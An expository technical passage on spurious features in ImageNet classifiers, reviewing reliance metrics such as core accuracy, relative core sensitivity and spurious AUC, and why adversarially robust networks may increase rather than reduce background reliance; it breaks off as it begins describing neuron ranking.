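# Training objectives that penalise reliance on spurious features using robust-model representations

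## Spurious features, robust classifiers and how reliance is measured

In image classification, a spurious feature is something that often appears in pictures of a class and that a classifier treats as evidence for the class, although it is not part of the object the class names. A standard example is the bird feeder in the "hummingbird" class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) report in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that a feeder is visible in about 15% of that class's training images, and part of one in another 15%. Classifiers trained on these images learn to associate the feeder, as well as the bird, with the class. Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four ImageNet classifiers all labelled "hummingbird".

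Networks also rely on spurious features where mistakes do more harm. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) cites a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did poorly on scans from other hospitals.

Researchers have tried to reduce classifiers' reliance on spurious features by changing the training loss or by correcting the classifier after training. One line of work identifies these features using the internal representations of a second, robust classifier, which is trained to make its predictions resistant to small adversarial changes in the image.

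### Core, spurious and harmful features

A core feature is a visual attribute that belongs to the object, such as a hummingbird's bill or wings. A spurious feature co-occurs with the object, is not part of it, and influences the classifier's prediction. Neuhaus and colleagues emphasise the last condition. If feeders often appear with hummingbirds but also appear without them, they are merely correlated with the class. They become spurious once a classifier treats them as a sign of the class. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) omits this condition from its definition, but it only examines features that strongly influence a trained model's predictions, so the two definitions nearly coincide in practice.

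Spurious features can help a classifier, just as context sometimes helps people. Singla and colleagues show a photograph that a classifier labels correctly because of the flame, although most of the matchstick is outside the frame. They also compared images that a robust network had wrongly assigned to a class with images it had correctly assigned to that class. For 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features. For 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features helped. Spurious features therefore hurt more often than they help, but a method that removes them all will lose some correct predictions.

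A spurious feature is *harmful* when it triggers the class prediction even though the class object is absent. Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, spurious class extension, the classifier predicts class $k$ on images in $S \setminus C_k$, which contain the spurious feature but not the class object. For example, it labels a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird". Test accuracy does little to reveal this error, because hummingbird feeders in ImageNet appear only in images of the class "hummingbird", where relying on the feeder gives the right answer.

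A spurious shared feature is a cue that appears in two classes, and the classifier associates it with the class where it is more frequent. Jets of water appear in ImageNet's pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat". This kind of feature does lower ordinary test accuracy. One feature can cause both kinds of harm. For example, hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers also appear in pictures of bees. Classifiers label photographs of bees sitting on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is a separate class.

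The image literature often calls core features "causal". The term overstates what the methods show, because they rely on human judgement about whether an attribute is part of the object. Singla and Feizi showed crowd workers a highlighted region and asked whether it lay on the main object, on a separate object or on the background. An earlier version of their study defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the object's label, which is closer to a causal question. They dropped this definition because it led workers to mark "limbs" as spurious for the class "dog", since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog.

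They offer a more formal account, a small graphical model in which the label and the spurious attributes are independent given the core attributes. They call the model incomplete because it leaves out other possible confounders, and the labels in their dataset do not depend on the model.

Under the part-of-the-object test, a feature is spurious only relative to a class. Singla and colleagues found one internal feature of a robust network that seems to respond to mountains. It is spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", and core for "valley" and "volcano". The test also works only for attributes that have a location in the image. Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss signals such as gender or race, which a heatmap cannot highlight because they have no such location.

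### The final layer of a classifier

The methods that use robust features nearly all work at the last step of the network. A classifier turns an image $x$ into a vector of numbers through many layers. The vector that enters the final, linear layer is $\phi(x) \in \mathbb{R}^D$, the *penultimate features*; in a ResNet-50, a common network with 50 layers, $D$ is 2,048. The final layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each class $k$, and it computes a score, the logit:

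$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k .$$

The class with the highest logit is the prediction, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts the logits into class probabilities.

Because the layer is linear, one can split the logit into the contributions of individual features. Neuhaus and colleagues define the *class-weighted features*

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x),$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The entries of $\psi_k(x)$ add up to $f_k(x) - b_k$, the logit minus its bias. So while $\phi(x)$ records how strongly each feature responds to the image, $\psi_k(x)$ records how much each response adds to, or takes from, the score of class $k$.

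Suppose a network has three features, which respond to a long bill, red plastic and open water, and its weights for "hummingbird" are $(2,\ 1.5,\ -1)$. An empty feeder near a pond might have $\phi = (0, 4, 1)$, which gives $\psi = (0, 6, -1)$. A hummingbird near the same pond, with no feeder, might have $\phi = (3, 0, 1)$, which gives $\psi = (6, 0, -1)$. The contributions sum to 5 for both images, so the classifier gives them the same score for the class. Only $\psi$ shows that the first image's score comes from the plastic. In a real network the features are not labelled, and a person has to look at images to work out what each one responds to.

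### Adversarial training and penalty terms

A standard classifier will often change its answer after a tiny, well-chosen change to the pixels that a person would not notice. Adversarial training is a defence against this. Singla and Feizi cite Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2018) for it. The objective is a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

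Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $y$ is the correct label, and $\ell$ is the classification loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For each training image, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on these perturbed images. In practice, training alternates between perturbing the images and updating the network.

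Researchers choose both the limit $\epsilon$ and how to measure the size of a perturbation. Singla and Feizi's network was trained against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 3 over the whole image, while Neuhaus and colleagues used a network trained against perturbations under several measures of size at once. Robust classifiers are less accurate than standard ones. The robust ResNet-50 of Neuhaus and colleagues classifies 57.4% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 81.2% for a standard ResNet-50 in their comparison, so few people would choose to deploy it. Researchers instead use its features to study the training data and other classifiers. These features can still be spurious, because the training objective does not distinguish the object from the rest of the picture, and a feeder remains as recognisable as a bird under a small perturbation.

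Telling a classifier to avoid the feeder takes something more, and the usual device is a penalty term. Ordinary training minimises the average classification loss, and any cue that lowers this loss is welcome, whether it is core or spurious. A penalty changes the sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta).$$

The term $R$ increases with some unwanted behaviour, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much avoiding that behaviour counts relative to classifying well. With $\lambda = 0$, training is ordinary. Increasing $\lambda$ leads to a smaller $R$ but more classification errors. The model will still use a spurious cue if the cue lowers the classification loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Singla and colleagues, for example, let $R$ measure how strongly the classification loss responds to changes in pixels outside the object. Defining such a term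 requires knowing which pixels lie outside the object, or which features are spurious, and labelling these by hand is expensive. A robust classifier can supply much of this information.

### Measuring reliance

Ordinary ("clean") accuracy cannot measure reliance on spurious features, since those features raise it. Researchers have settled on two kinds of test, in which they either damage part of the image and observe the effect on the classifier, or show the classifier the spurious feature alone.

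Singla and colleagues take the first approach. Their premise is that noise in a region should make no difference to a classifier that does not use the region. For each image they have a mask $c$, with values near 1 on the core region and near 0 elsewhere. *Core accuracy* is accuracy with Gaussian noise everywhere except the core region, and *spurious accuracy* is accuracy with the noise on the core region:

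$$\mathrm{acc}^{(C)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{Y}} \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{x \in D_i} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x + \sigma\, z \odot (1-c)) = i\big],$$

$$\mathrm{acc}^{(S)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{Y}} \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{x \in D_i} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x + \sigma\, z \odot c) = i\big].$$

In these formulas, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes, $D_i$ is the set of test images of class $i$ that have a core mask, $h$ is the classifier's prediction, $z$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Singla and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.25. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. A classifier that relies on the object should have a high core accuracy and a low spurious accuracy.

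The class "drake" illustrates how heavily a model can rely on spurious features. A standard ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 95.4% on this class. When Singla and Feizi added noise to any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points. Noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, reduced it by at most 4.6 points. Their original definitions of core and spurious accuracy were flawed because they computed the two on different sets of images and the core and spurious masks could overlap. The later definitions above use the same images for both and define the non-core region as the complement of the core mask.

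One difficulty remains. Some networks tolerate noise well wherever it falls, and for them the two accuracies lie close together whatever the network relies on. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), by Mazda Moayeri and colleagues, dealt with this by normalising the gap between noise on the foreground and noise on the background. Singla and colleagues adapted that metric as *relative core sensitivity*:

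$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}^{(C)} - \mathrm{acc}^{(S)}}{2\min(\bar a,\ 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{\mathrm{acc}^{(C)} + \mathrm{acc}^{(S)}}{2}.$$

The average $\bar a$ is a proxy for general robustness to noise, and the denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. If $\bar a$ is below one half, the gap is largest when spurious accuracy is 0 and core accuracy is $2\bar a$. If $\bar a$ is above one half, core accuracy reaches its maximum of 1 before spurious accuracy reaches 0, so the largest gap is $2(1-\bar a)$.

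A ResNet-50 that Singla and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had a core accuracy of 52.02% and a spurious accuracy of 12.12%. The gap is 0.399 and the average is 0.3207, so the largest possible gap is 0.6414 and RCS is $0.399 / 0.6414 \approx 0.62$. They report 0.624, an average over four training runs. An RCS of 1 means the gap is as large as possible, 0 means noise lowers accuracy equally in both regions, and a negative value means noise outside the object lowers it more.

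A drawback of the normalisation is that very different networks can get the same score. In the same study, a small vision transformer has core and spurious accuracies of 36.81% and 11.73%, while a ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network, has 91.19% and 71.78%. Both have an RCS of about 0.52, so it makes sense to read RCS alongside core accuracy.

The noise test always leaves the object in the picture, even if under noise, so it cannot tell whether a spurious feature is harmful in the strict sense. Neuhaus and colleagues also object that it depends on the quality of the masks. They built a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, of real photographs that show a spurious feature without the class object, with 75 images for each of 100 classes. Their *spurious score* compares these with ordinary test images of the class. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$. Then

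$$\mathrm{AUC}_k = \Pr\big[\,p_k(x) > p_k(x')\,\big],$$

where $x$ is a random test image of class $k$ and $x'$ a random image with only the spurious feature, and a tie counts as half. The mean over all classes is the mAUC. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, which makes 3,750 pairs for "hummingbird", each of a real hummingbird and, say, an empty feeder. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the hummingbird gets the higher probability. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that cannot tell the two groups apart scores 0.5.

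AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value can hide many wrong predictions. For the class "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting, a large modern network (ConvNeXt-L) reaches an AUC of 0.93. It still labels at least 71% of the handwriting images "quill", but with slightly less confidence than it has for real quills. For "puck", the AUC is 0.69, and the network labels every image without a puck "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that it never learned to recognise the puck itself, because pucks are tiny or invisible in the training photographs, while ice hockey players are easy to see.

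The 71% in the quill example is a *spurious prediction rate*, the share of images without the class object that a classifier still assigns to the class. MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, call this quantity "spurious accuracy", which is easily confused with the measure of Singla and colleagues. That measure is the share of correct predictions on images that contain the object, with noise added to the core region, whereas the 2024 work counts mistaken predictions. From here on, "spurious accuracy" refers only to the measure of Singla and colleagues, and "spurious prediction rate" to the 2024 one.

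RCS and mAUC both already depend on a robust classifier. Its activations supply the core masks for RCS and helped retrieve the photographs for mAUC. Methods for reducing reliance use robust classifiers in four roles. As a region marker, the robust model indicates which pixels belong to the object. As a source of directions, it identifies the combinations of features that carry a spurious cue, which a correction can subtract from the logit. As a similarity measure, it measures how similar two images' class-weighted features are. The published loss built on this idea, from MaungMaung and colleagues, fine-tunes an image generator and does not train a classifier. As a teacher, the robust model provides outputs or features for another network to imitate.

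## Why robust features might separate spurious from causal signals, and where the argument fails

A robust classifier would be a powerful tool against spurious features if its own features were mostly core ones. One could then train another classifier to agree with it, and nobody would have to label anything. The argument that adversarial training produces such features has four premises:

1. Classifiers use predictive patterns that a tiny perturbation can flip.
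2. Adversarial training removes these patterns.
3. People can see and recognise the patterns that remain.
4. Many shortcuts, such as colour, are fragile, so adversarial training removes them too.

The first three premises are roughly right, though the second needs a correction. The fourth is true of some shortcuts but not of others, such as a bird feeder.

### Robust and non-robust features

The first premise comes from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that small perturbations fool classifiers because classifiers use real but delicate regularities in the data. Their definitions, slightly simplified, concern a problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. It is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average:

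$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 .$$

It is *robustly useful* if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the size limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

Suppose that $y f(x)$ averages 0.3 for one feature and 2 for another, and that an attacker can lower either average by 0.5. The first feature is useful without an attack but non-robust, because the attack lowers its average to −0.2 and it then points to the wrong class. The second feature's average falls to 1.5, so it is still good evidence for the correct class. This vocabulary is still current. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning* (2025) describes attackers as perturbing "highly predictive, non-robust features".

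Neither definition requires a feature to be part of the object being classified. A feature is robust if the classes lie far apart on it compared with how far the attacker can move it, and a bird feeder can meet that condition just as a wing can.

Adversarial training discourages non-robust features because the attack turns them into misleading evidence. A network that relies heavily on them has a high loss on the perturbed images, so training reduces their weight. However, it does not remove them entirely. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, froze the feature extractors of robust networks and retrained only the final linear layer on unperturbed images. For an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with $\epsilon = 3$, ordinary accuracy rose from 62.83% to 64.06%, while accuracy under attack fell from 38.94% to 34.53%. The effect was much larger for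 a ResNet-18 trained with the same $\epsilon$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 59.25% to 67.69%, and its accuracy under attack fell from 22.85% to 8.71%.

The penultimate features $\phi(x)$ of a robust network still contain some fragile information, which the original final layer mostly ignores. This is a reason to prefer the class-weighted features $\psi_k(x)$, which include the final layer's weights, for studying what the robust classifier uses. The remaining fragile information also means that a robust network may lose robustness under further training. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* starts from the hypothesis that networks pick up non-robust features, and lose robustness, as they adapt to a new task.

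### Features that people can see

The third premise concerns what is often called the generative property of robust networks. To find out what a feature responds to, one can start from some image and repeatedly change its pixels in the direction that increases the feature most:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x \phi_j(x),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. In a standard network this usually produces faint noise. The feature's value shoots up while the picture looks the same to a person, which is just what makes adversarial examples possible. In a robust network, invisible changes barely move the feature, so the procedure has to make visible ones, and these tend to resemble whatever the feature responds to in photographs. A feature that responds to beaks draws beaks.

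Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). They also found, as Carletti and colleagues note, that one can invert a robust representation, recovering an image from its feature vector. The property seems fairly durable, since Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues observe in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) that a robust network's human-aligned representations persist even after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

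A visualisation of a robust feature need not show a complete object. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen report in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) that adversarial training narrows the inputs that strongly activate a neuron to simple patterns. Hidden neurons in their robust networks detected low-level features and had no strong bias towards either shape or texture. A person looking at the images that most activate such a neuron might see a red blur instead of a feeder.

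### Are shortcuts fragile?

If shortcuts were generally non-robust, adversarial training would discourage them along with other fragile features. Praneeth Netrapalli of Google Research India gives evidence for this in two sets of slides, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* and *Towards neural networks robust to distributions shifts*. Simplicity bias is networks' tendency to rely on the simplest predictive features and neglect more complex ones. The test data are coloured images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, in which most 0s are red and most 1s are yellow.

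Netrapalli and his collaborators trained one model on data where colour predicted the label perfectly, and another on data where shape did. Both reached 99% accuracy on ordinary test images. Under an adversarial perturbation of size 0.1, the colour model's accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two digits, and the shape model's fell to 85%. These figures are from the slides and do not appear in the paper behind that part of them, *DAFT* by Nasery, Addepalli and colleagues (2022). *DAFT* reports a related measurement on coloured pictures of clothing, where an attack changed colour features by up to 11 times their own value and shape features by at most 0.4 times.

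Part of the explanation may be that networks store the same simple cue in many features. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell the digits 1 and 5 apart in images where one digit appeared mostly on reddish backgrounds and the other mostly on greenish ones. Of the network's 32 penultimate features, 26 had a correlation of more than 90% with colour, and only 4 had one that high with shape. Its accuracy was 99.9% on images like the training data and 59.1% when the colours were random.

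They analyse how such duplication affects the final layer in a model with two equally informative cues, colour and shape. Training tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the smallest possible weights. If the network holds $d$ copies of the colour cue and one of the shape cue, this classifier gives each of the $d+1$ features the weight $2/(d+1)$. With $d = 5$, the total weight is $10/6 \approx 1.67$ for colour and $2/6 \approx 0.33$ for shape. A shift in colour then moves the output five times as much as an equal shift in shape, and an attacker who changes the background moves all five colour copies together.

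All of this evidence comes from colour cues that researchers added to simple images. In photographs, robust networks seem to rely on colour more than standard ones do. Carletti and colleagues replaced every pixel of each test image with the image's average colour, leaving colour as the only cue. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, a standard ResNet-18 classified 8.00% of these single-colour images correctly, and robust versions classified between 15.57% and 17.57%. On ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.264% and the most robust one scored 0.428%. These accuracies are tiny, but robust networks scored higher than standard ones across the architectures they tried.

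In a second experiment, Carletti and colleagues drew a coloured border around each image. A border five pixels wide covers less than 9% of an ImageNet picture and leaves the object nearly untouched, but it reduced the accuracy of robust networks more than twice as much as it did for standard ones. They suspect that robust networks rely on simple features because many of their internal feature maps duplicate one another, which leaves less capacity for complex concepts.

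*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also found colour to be a weak point. Adversarially fine-tuned networks handled attack patterns with new geometry, but all of them did worse on a colour scheme absent from training. Netrapalli concludes in his slides that adversarial training does not fix simplicity bias.

Robust networks rely less on texture than standard ones do. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues, for example, found their robust ResNet-50 more accurate than a standard one on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset that replaces natural textures with those of paintings. This does not show that robust networks rely less on spurious features, because an object's texture is part of the object. A tiger's stripes are a core feature in the sense used here, and ignoring them does not make a network less dependent on the jungle in the background.

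The two sets of colour results need not conflict. Colour is fragile when an attack within the size limit can push an image across the border between the classes' colours, and robust when the colours are too far apart for that.

### A feeder is a robust feature

A bird feeder is large and contrasts with the background in colour and outline, so a typical attack can do little to hide it. An image at the usual input size has $224 \times 224$ pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. If these are scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of Euclidean length 3, the limit for Singla and Feizi's robust network, changes each value by about 0.008 when spread evenly. That is about 2 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. If the attacker concentrates the whole perturbation on a feeder 60 pixels wide and 60 high, each value there changes by about 0.03, or 7 levels, which leaves a red feeder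 plainly recognisable.

Adversarial training therefore does not penalise reliance on the feeder, and it may even do harm. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) altered images by adjusting the activations inside an image generator. Adjusting early layers changed coarse properties of the image, while adjusting later layers changed fine detail. They found that adversarial training on pixels made classifiers less robust to the coarse changes than ordinary training did.

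### Why adversarial training can increase reliance

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that training a network to be less vulnerable to adversarial attack often makes it rely more on spurious correlations. They were responding to the view, which they trace to Ilyas and colleagues among others, that networks are vulnerable because they rely on such correlations. If that were the whole explanation, the training should reduce this reliance.

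Their theory uses a linear model that predicts a number:

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{*}\rangle + W .$$

The features $X$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and $W$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. Some features are core and the rest are spurious, and the true weights $\theta^{*}$ are zero on every spurious feature. Once the core features are known, the spurious ones therefore add no information about the target, however strongly they correlate with it. Ordinary least squares would give them no weight given enough data, so any weight they get from adversarial training must be due to the attack.

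The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$ to maximise the squared error. For given weights $\theta$, it can move the prediction by at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the *dual norm*, defined by $1/p + 1/q = 1$. It will always move the prediction further from the target. If $r = Y - \langle X, \theta\rangle$ is the error before the attack, the squared error after it is

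$$\big(|r| + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2 .$$

The error $r$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta-\theta^{*})^{\top}\Sigma(\theta-\theta^{*}) + \sigma_w^2$, and its average absolute value is $c_1\sigma_\theta$, with $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. Expanding the square and averaging gives the adversarial loss:

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = \sigma_\theta^2 + 2c_1\,\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2 .$$

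The first term is the ordinary squared error. The others grow with the size of the weights, so adversarial training acts much like a penalty on large weights. Moayeri and colleagues prove an equivalent form of this formula and show that the loss is convex, so any minimum a numerical search finds is global.

Everything then depends on which norm measures the weights:

- An $\ell_2$ attack, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, penalises the Euclidean length of the weights. It is cheaper to divide a given total weight between two correlated features than to put it all on one.
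- An $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the sum of all the changes, penalises only the largest weight. This also favours spreading the weight.
- An $\ell_\infty$ attack, which limits the change to each feature separately, penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Dividing the weight saves nothing.

Moayeri and colleagues also describe this as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model uses only core features, an attacker with an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ budget will use all of it to change those features. This leaves the spurious features unchanged, so the model gains by using them too, even though they are worse predictors. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every feature by the full $\epsilon$ at once, so using spurious features doesn't help the model avoid the attack unless they are on a larger scale than the core ones, which makes a change of $\epsilon$ matter less.

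They checked this numerically in a model with two core and three spurious features, measuring reliance as the share of the total squared weight on the spurious features. For $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, this share grew with $\epsilon$. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the model relied on the spurious features only when they were multiplied by a large enough factor. The theorem establishes the formula for the loss, but the growth in reliance was shown only in these numerical solutions.

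They also compared an adversarially trained model that could use all five features with one restricted to the core features, and then disturbed the correlations between core and spurious features. Before this change, either model could have the lower loss. Afterwards, the model with access to all five features consistently had the higher loss.

### A worked example

The mechanism is easier to see in a smaller example that replaces the exact adversarial loss with squared error plus a penalty on the weights. The target equals the core feature, $y = x_c$. The spurious feature $x_s$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_c$, and both features have mean 0 and variance 1. The model predicts $a x_c + b x_s$.

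Without a penalty, least squares gives $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, since the core feature predicts the target perfectly. Now add $0.1\,(a^2 + b^2)$, which imitates an $\ell_2$ attack. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

$$1.1\,a + 0.8\,b = 1, \qquad 0.8\,a + 1.1\,b = 0.8 .$$

The solution is $a = 0.46/0.57 \approx 0.81$ and $b = 0.08/0.57 \approx 0.14$. The spurious feature adds no new information, but the model uses it because doing so lowers the penalised loss. That loss is 0.100 at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, 0.091 for the best solution with the core feature alone ($a \approx 0.91$), and 0.081 for the solution that uses both. As the penalty rises from 0.1 to 1, the spurious weight rises from about 17% to about 59% of the core weight.

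An absolute-value penalty, $\lambda(|a| + |b|)$, imitates an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Suppose that someone multiplies the spurious feature by a scale $s$. With $b = 0$, the best core weight is $a = 1 - \lambda/2$ (for $\lambda$ below 2), which leaves an error of $(\lambda/2)\,x_c$. Raising $b$ slightly from zero reduces the squared error at the rate $\lambda \times 0.8s$ and increases the penalty at the rate $\lambda$. The change pays only if

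$$0.8\,s > 1 ,$$

that is, if scale times correlation exceeds 1. At the original scale the product is 0.8 and the spurious weight stays at exactly 0. Above a scale of 1.25, the model starts to use the feature, though only a little at first: with $s = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ the weights are about 0.92 and 0.02.

The stand-in exaggerates how readily the model uses the spurious feature in one respect. In this noise-free example, the exact $\ell_2$ loss keeps the spurious weight at 0 until $\epsilon$ reaches about 0.48, because below that level, losing the perfect prediction would increase the loss more than the added robustness would reduce it. If the target contains noise, as in the model of Moayeri and colleagues, no prediction is perfect and the spurious weight is positive for any small attack.

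Larger features in a photograph generally take larger perturbations to change. For example, changing a feeder that fills a third of the picture usually takes a larger perturbation than changing a distant hummingbird's bill.

### Twenty robust networks

Image classifiers are not linear, so the theory needs testing on them. Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty robust networks trained on ImageNet with standard versions of the same architectures. The robust networks were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained against $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with five attack limits for each norm.

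Robust networks are less accurate in general, so a lower score on a difficult test proves little. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided each network's accuracy on each test by its ordinary ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was about the same for all the networks on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures with noise, blur and other corruptions. These corruptions damage both the object and its background but leave the correlation between them intact. ObjectNet contains photographs that crowd workers took of household objects in their own homes, against unusual backgrounds and at unusual angles. On the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, the robust networks had lower ratios than the standard ones. This suggests that robust networks lose more accuracy when correlations are broken, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the background from other effects, because ObjectNet also changes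 the viewpoint and the rotation of the object.

Two tests with noise measure reliance on the background more directly. On Salient ImageNet-1M, the set of images with core masks from Singla and colleagues, relative core sensitivity fell as the perturbation limit for $\ell_2$ training rose. Singla and colleagues had already recorded such a fall, from 0.44 to 0.38 in one comparison. The equivalent measure also fell under $\ell_2$ training on RIVAL10, a smaller set with ten broad classes and object outlines.

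With $\ell_\infty$ training, sensitivity to the object fell on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet-1M. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that scale explains the difference. With a thousand classes, a small change is enough to make a background look like that of another class, whereas the backgrounds of ten broad classes differ more. This fits the theory, but they did not measure the scale of the spurious features in either dataset.

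The other two benchmarks paste objects onto new backgrounds. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. In one version, each object gets a background from another image of its own class, and in the other, it gets one from a random class. The *background gap* is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$-trained networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained ones had a larger gap than the standard networks. When the background came from a random class, the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy and the ResNet-50 with $\ell_2$ training at $\epsilon = 5$ lost 18.9%.

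The Waterbirds task is to classify birds as land birds or water birds. In 95% of the training images, land birds appear over land and water birds over water, and half of the test images reverse the pairing. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network's feature extractor and trained only a new final layer on these images. All ten $\ell_2$-trained networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained ones lost more accuracy on the reversed pairings than the standard network of the same architecture did. On both pasted-background benchmarks, the gaps grew almost steadily with $\epsilon$.

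The results for $\ell_2$ training are strong because four kinds of test agree and only one network out of ten departs from the pattern on ImageNet-9. For $\ell_\infty$ training, five out of ten and six out of ten are about what would be expected if the training had no effect, so the paper's general claim that robust networks rely more on backgrounds holds mainly for $\ell_2$. All twenty networks also belong to one family of architectures. The difference between the norms matters in practice because Singla and Feizi use an $\ell_2$-trained network to look for spurious features. The robust ResNet-50 of Neuhaus and colleagues, trained against several kinds of perturbation at once, does poorly on their test for harmful spurious features, with an mAUC of 0.630.

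### When a spurious feature improves robustness

Moayeri and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, testing whether adding a spurious feature could make a network harder to attack. They slightly increased one colour channel throughout each CIFAR-10 image. Most images from the first five classes became redder and most from the other five greener, while a minority got the opposite tint. They varied the ratio of majority to minority, trained a ResNet-18 at each ratio, and attacked it on test images with the same mixture of tints.

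A more reliable tint improved ordinary accuracy, as expected, but it improved accuracy under attack much more. The difference in accuracy between the most and least reliable tints was up to four times as large under attack as without. Moayeri and colleagues call the example contrived and allow that other spurious features may well make networks more vulnerable.

The experiment still poses a problem for the fourth premise because the shortcut is colour, the same kind of cue that fell to 53% in Netrapalli's test. One colour cue made a classifier easy to attack, while another made it harder. Whether a cue is spurious therefore does not determine whether it is robust, or vice versa.

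### What the premises support

The premises that hold still support using robust features to identify spurious cues. A cue that a robust classifier relies on has to survive small perturbations, so a person can usually see it. A person can then name the cue by looking at images generated to maximise a feature, or at the photographs that activate it most. If the robust classifier uses feeders to recognise hummingbirds, there is a good chance of finding a feature that visibly responds to feeders. The classifier's heavier reliance on backgrounds can even help here, because spurious cues are more prominent in its features.

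A person must still decide which of the named cues are spurious, because robust usefulness doesn't distinguish them. The feeder feature and the wing feature both pass that test, and their visualisations are equally clear.

A search inside a robust network can also miss spurious features, because adversarial training may have taught the network to disregard a faint pattern or slight colour difference that a standard classifier depends on. Robust features also can't serve as a training target without that human judgement, because a loss that simply rewarded a classifier for matching them would teach it to rely on the feeder as well as the bird.

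## Finding and labelling spurious features inside a robust classifier

A robust ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate features and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which gives about two million feature-class pairs that a person could in principle judge as core or spurious. Two procedures reduce these to a few thousand candidates. Singla and Feizi select the single neurons (single entries of $\phi(x)$) that contribute most to each class. Neuhaus and colleagues select combinations of neurons that vary together across a class's training images. In both, people then look at pictures of what each candidate responds to and decide whether what they see is part of the object.

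### Ranking single neurons

Let $J_k$ be the set of training images that the robust network assigns to class $k$. Singla and Feizi define the importance of neuron $j$ for this class as

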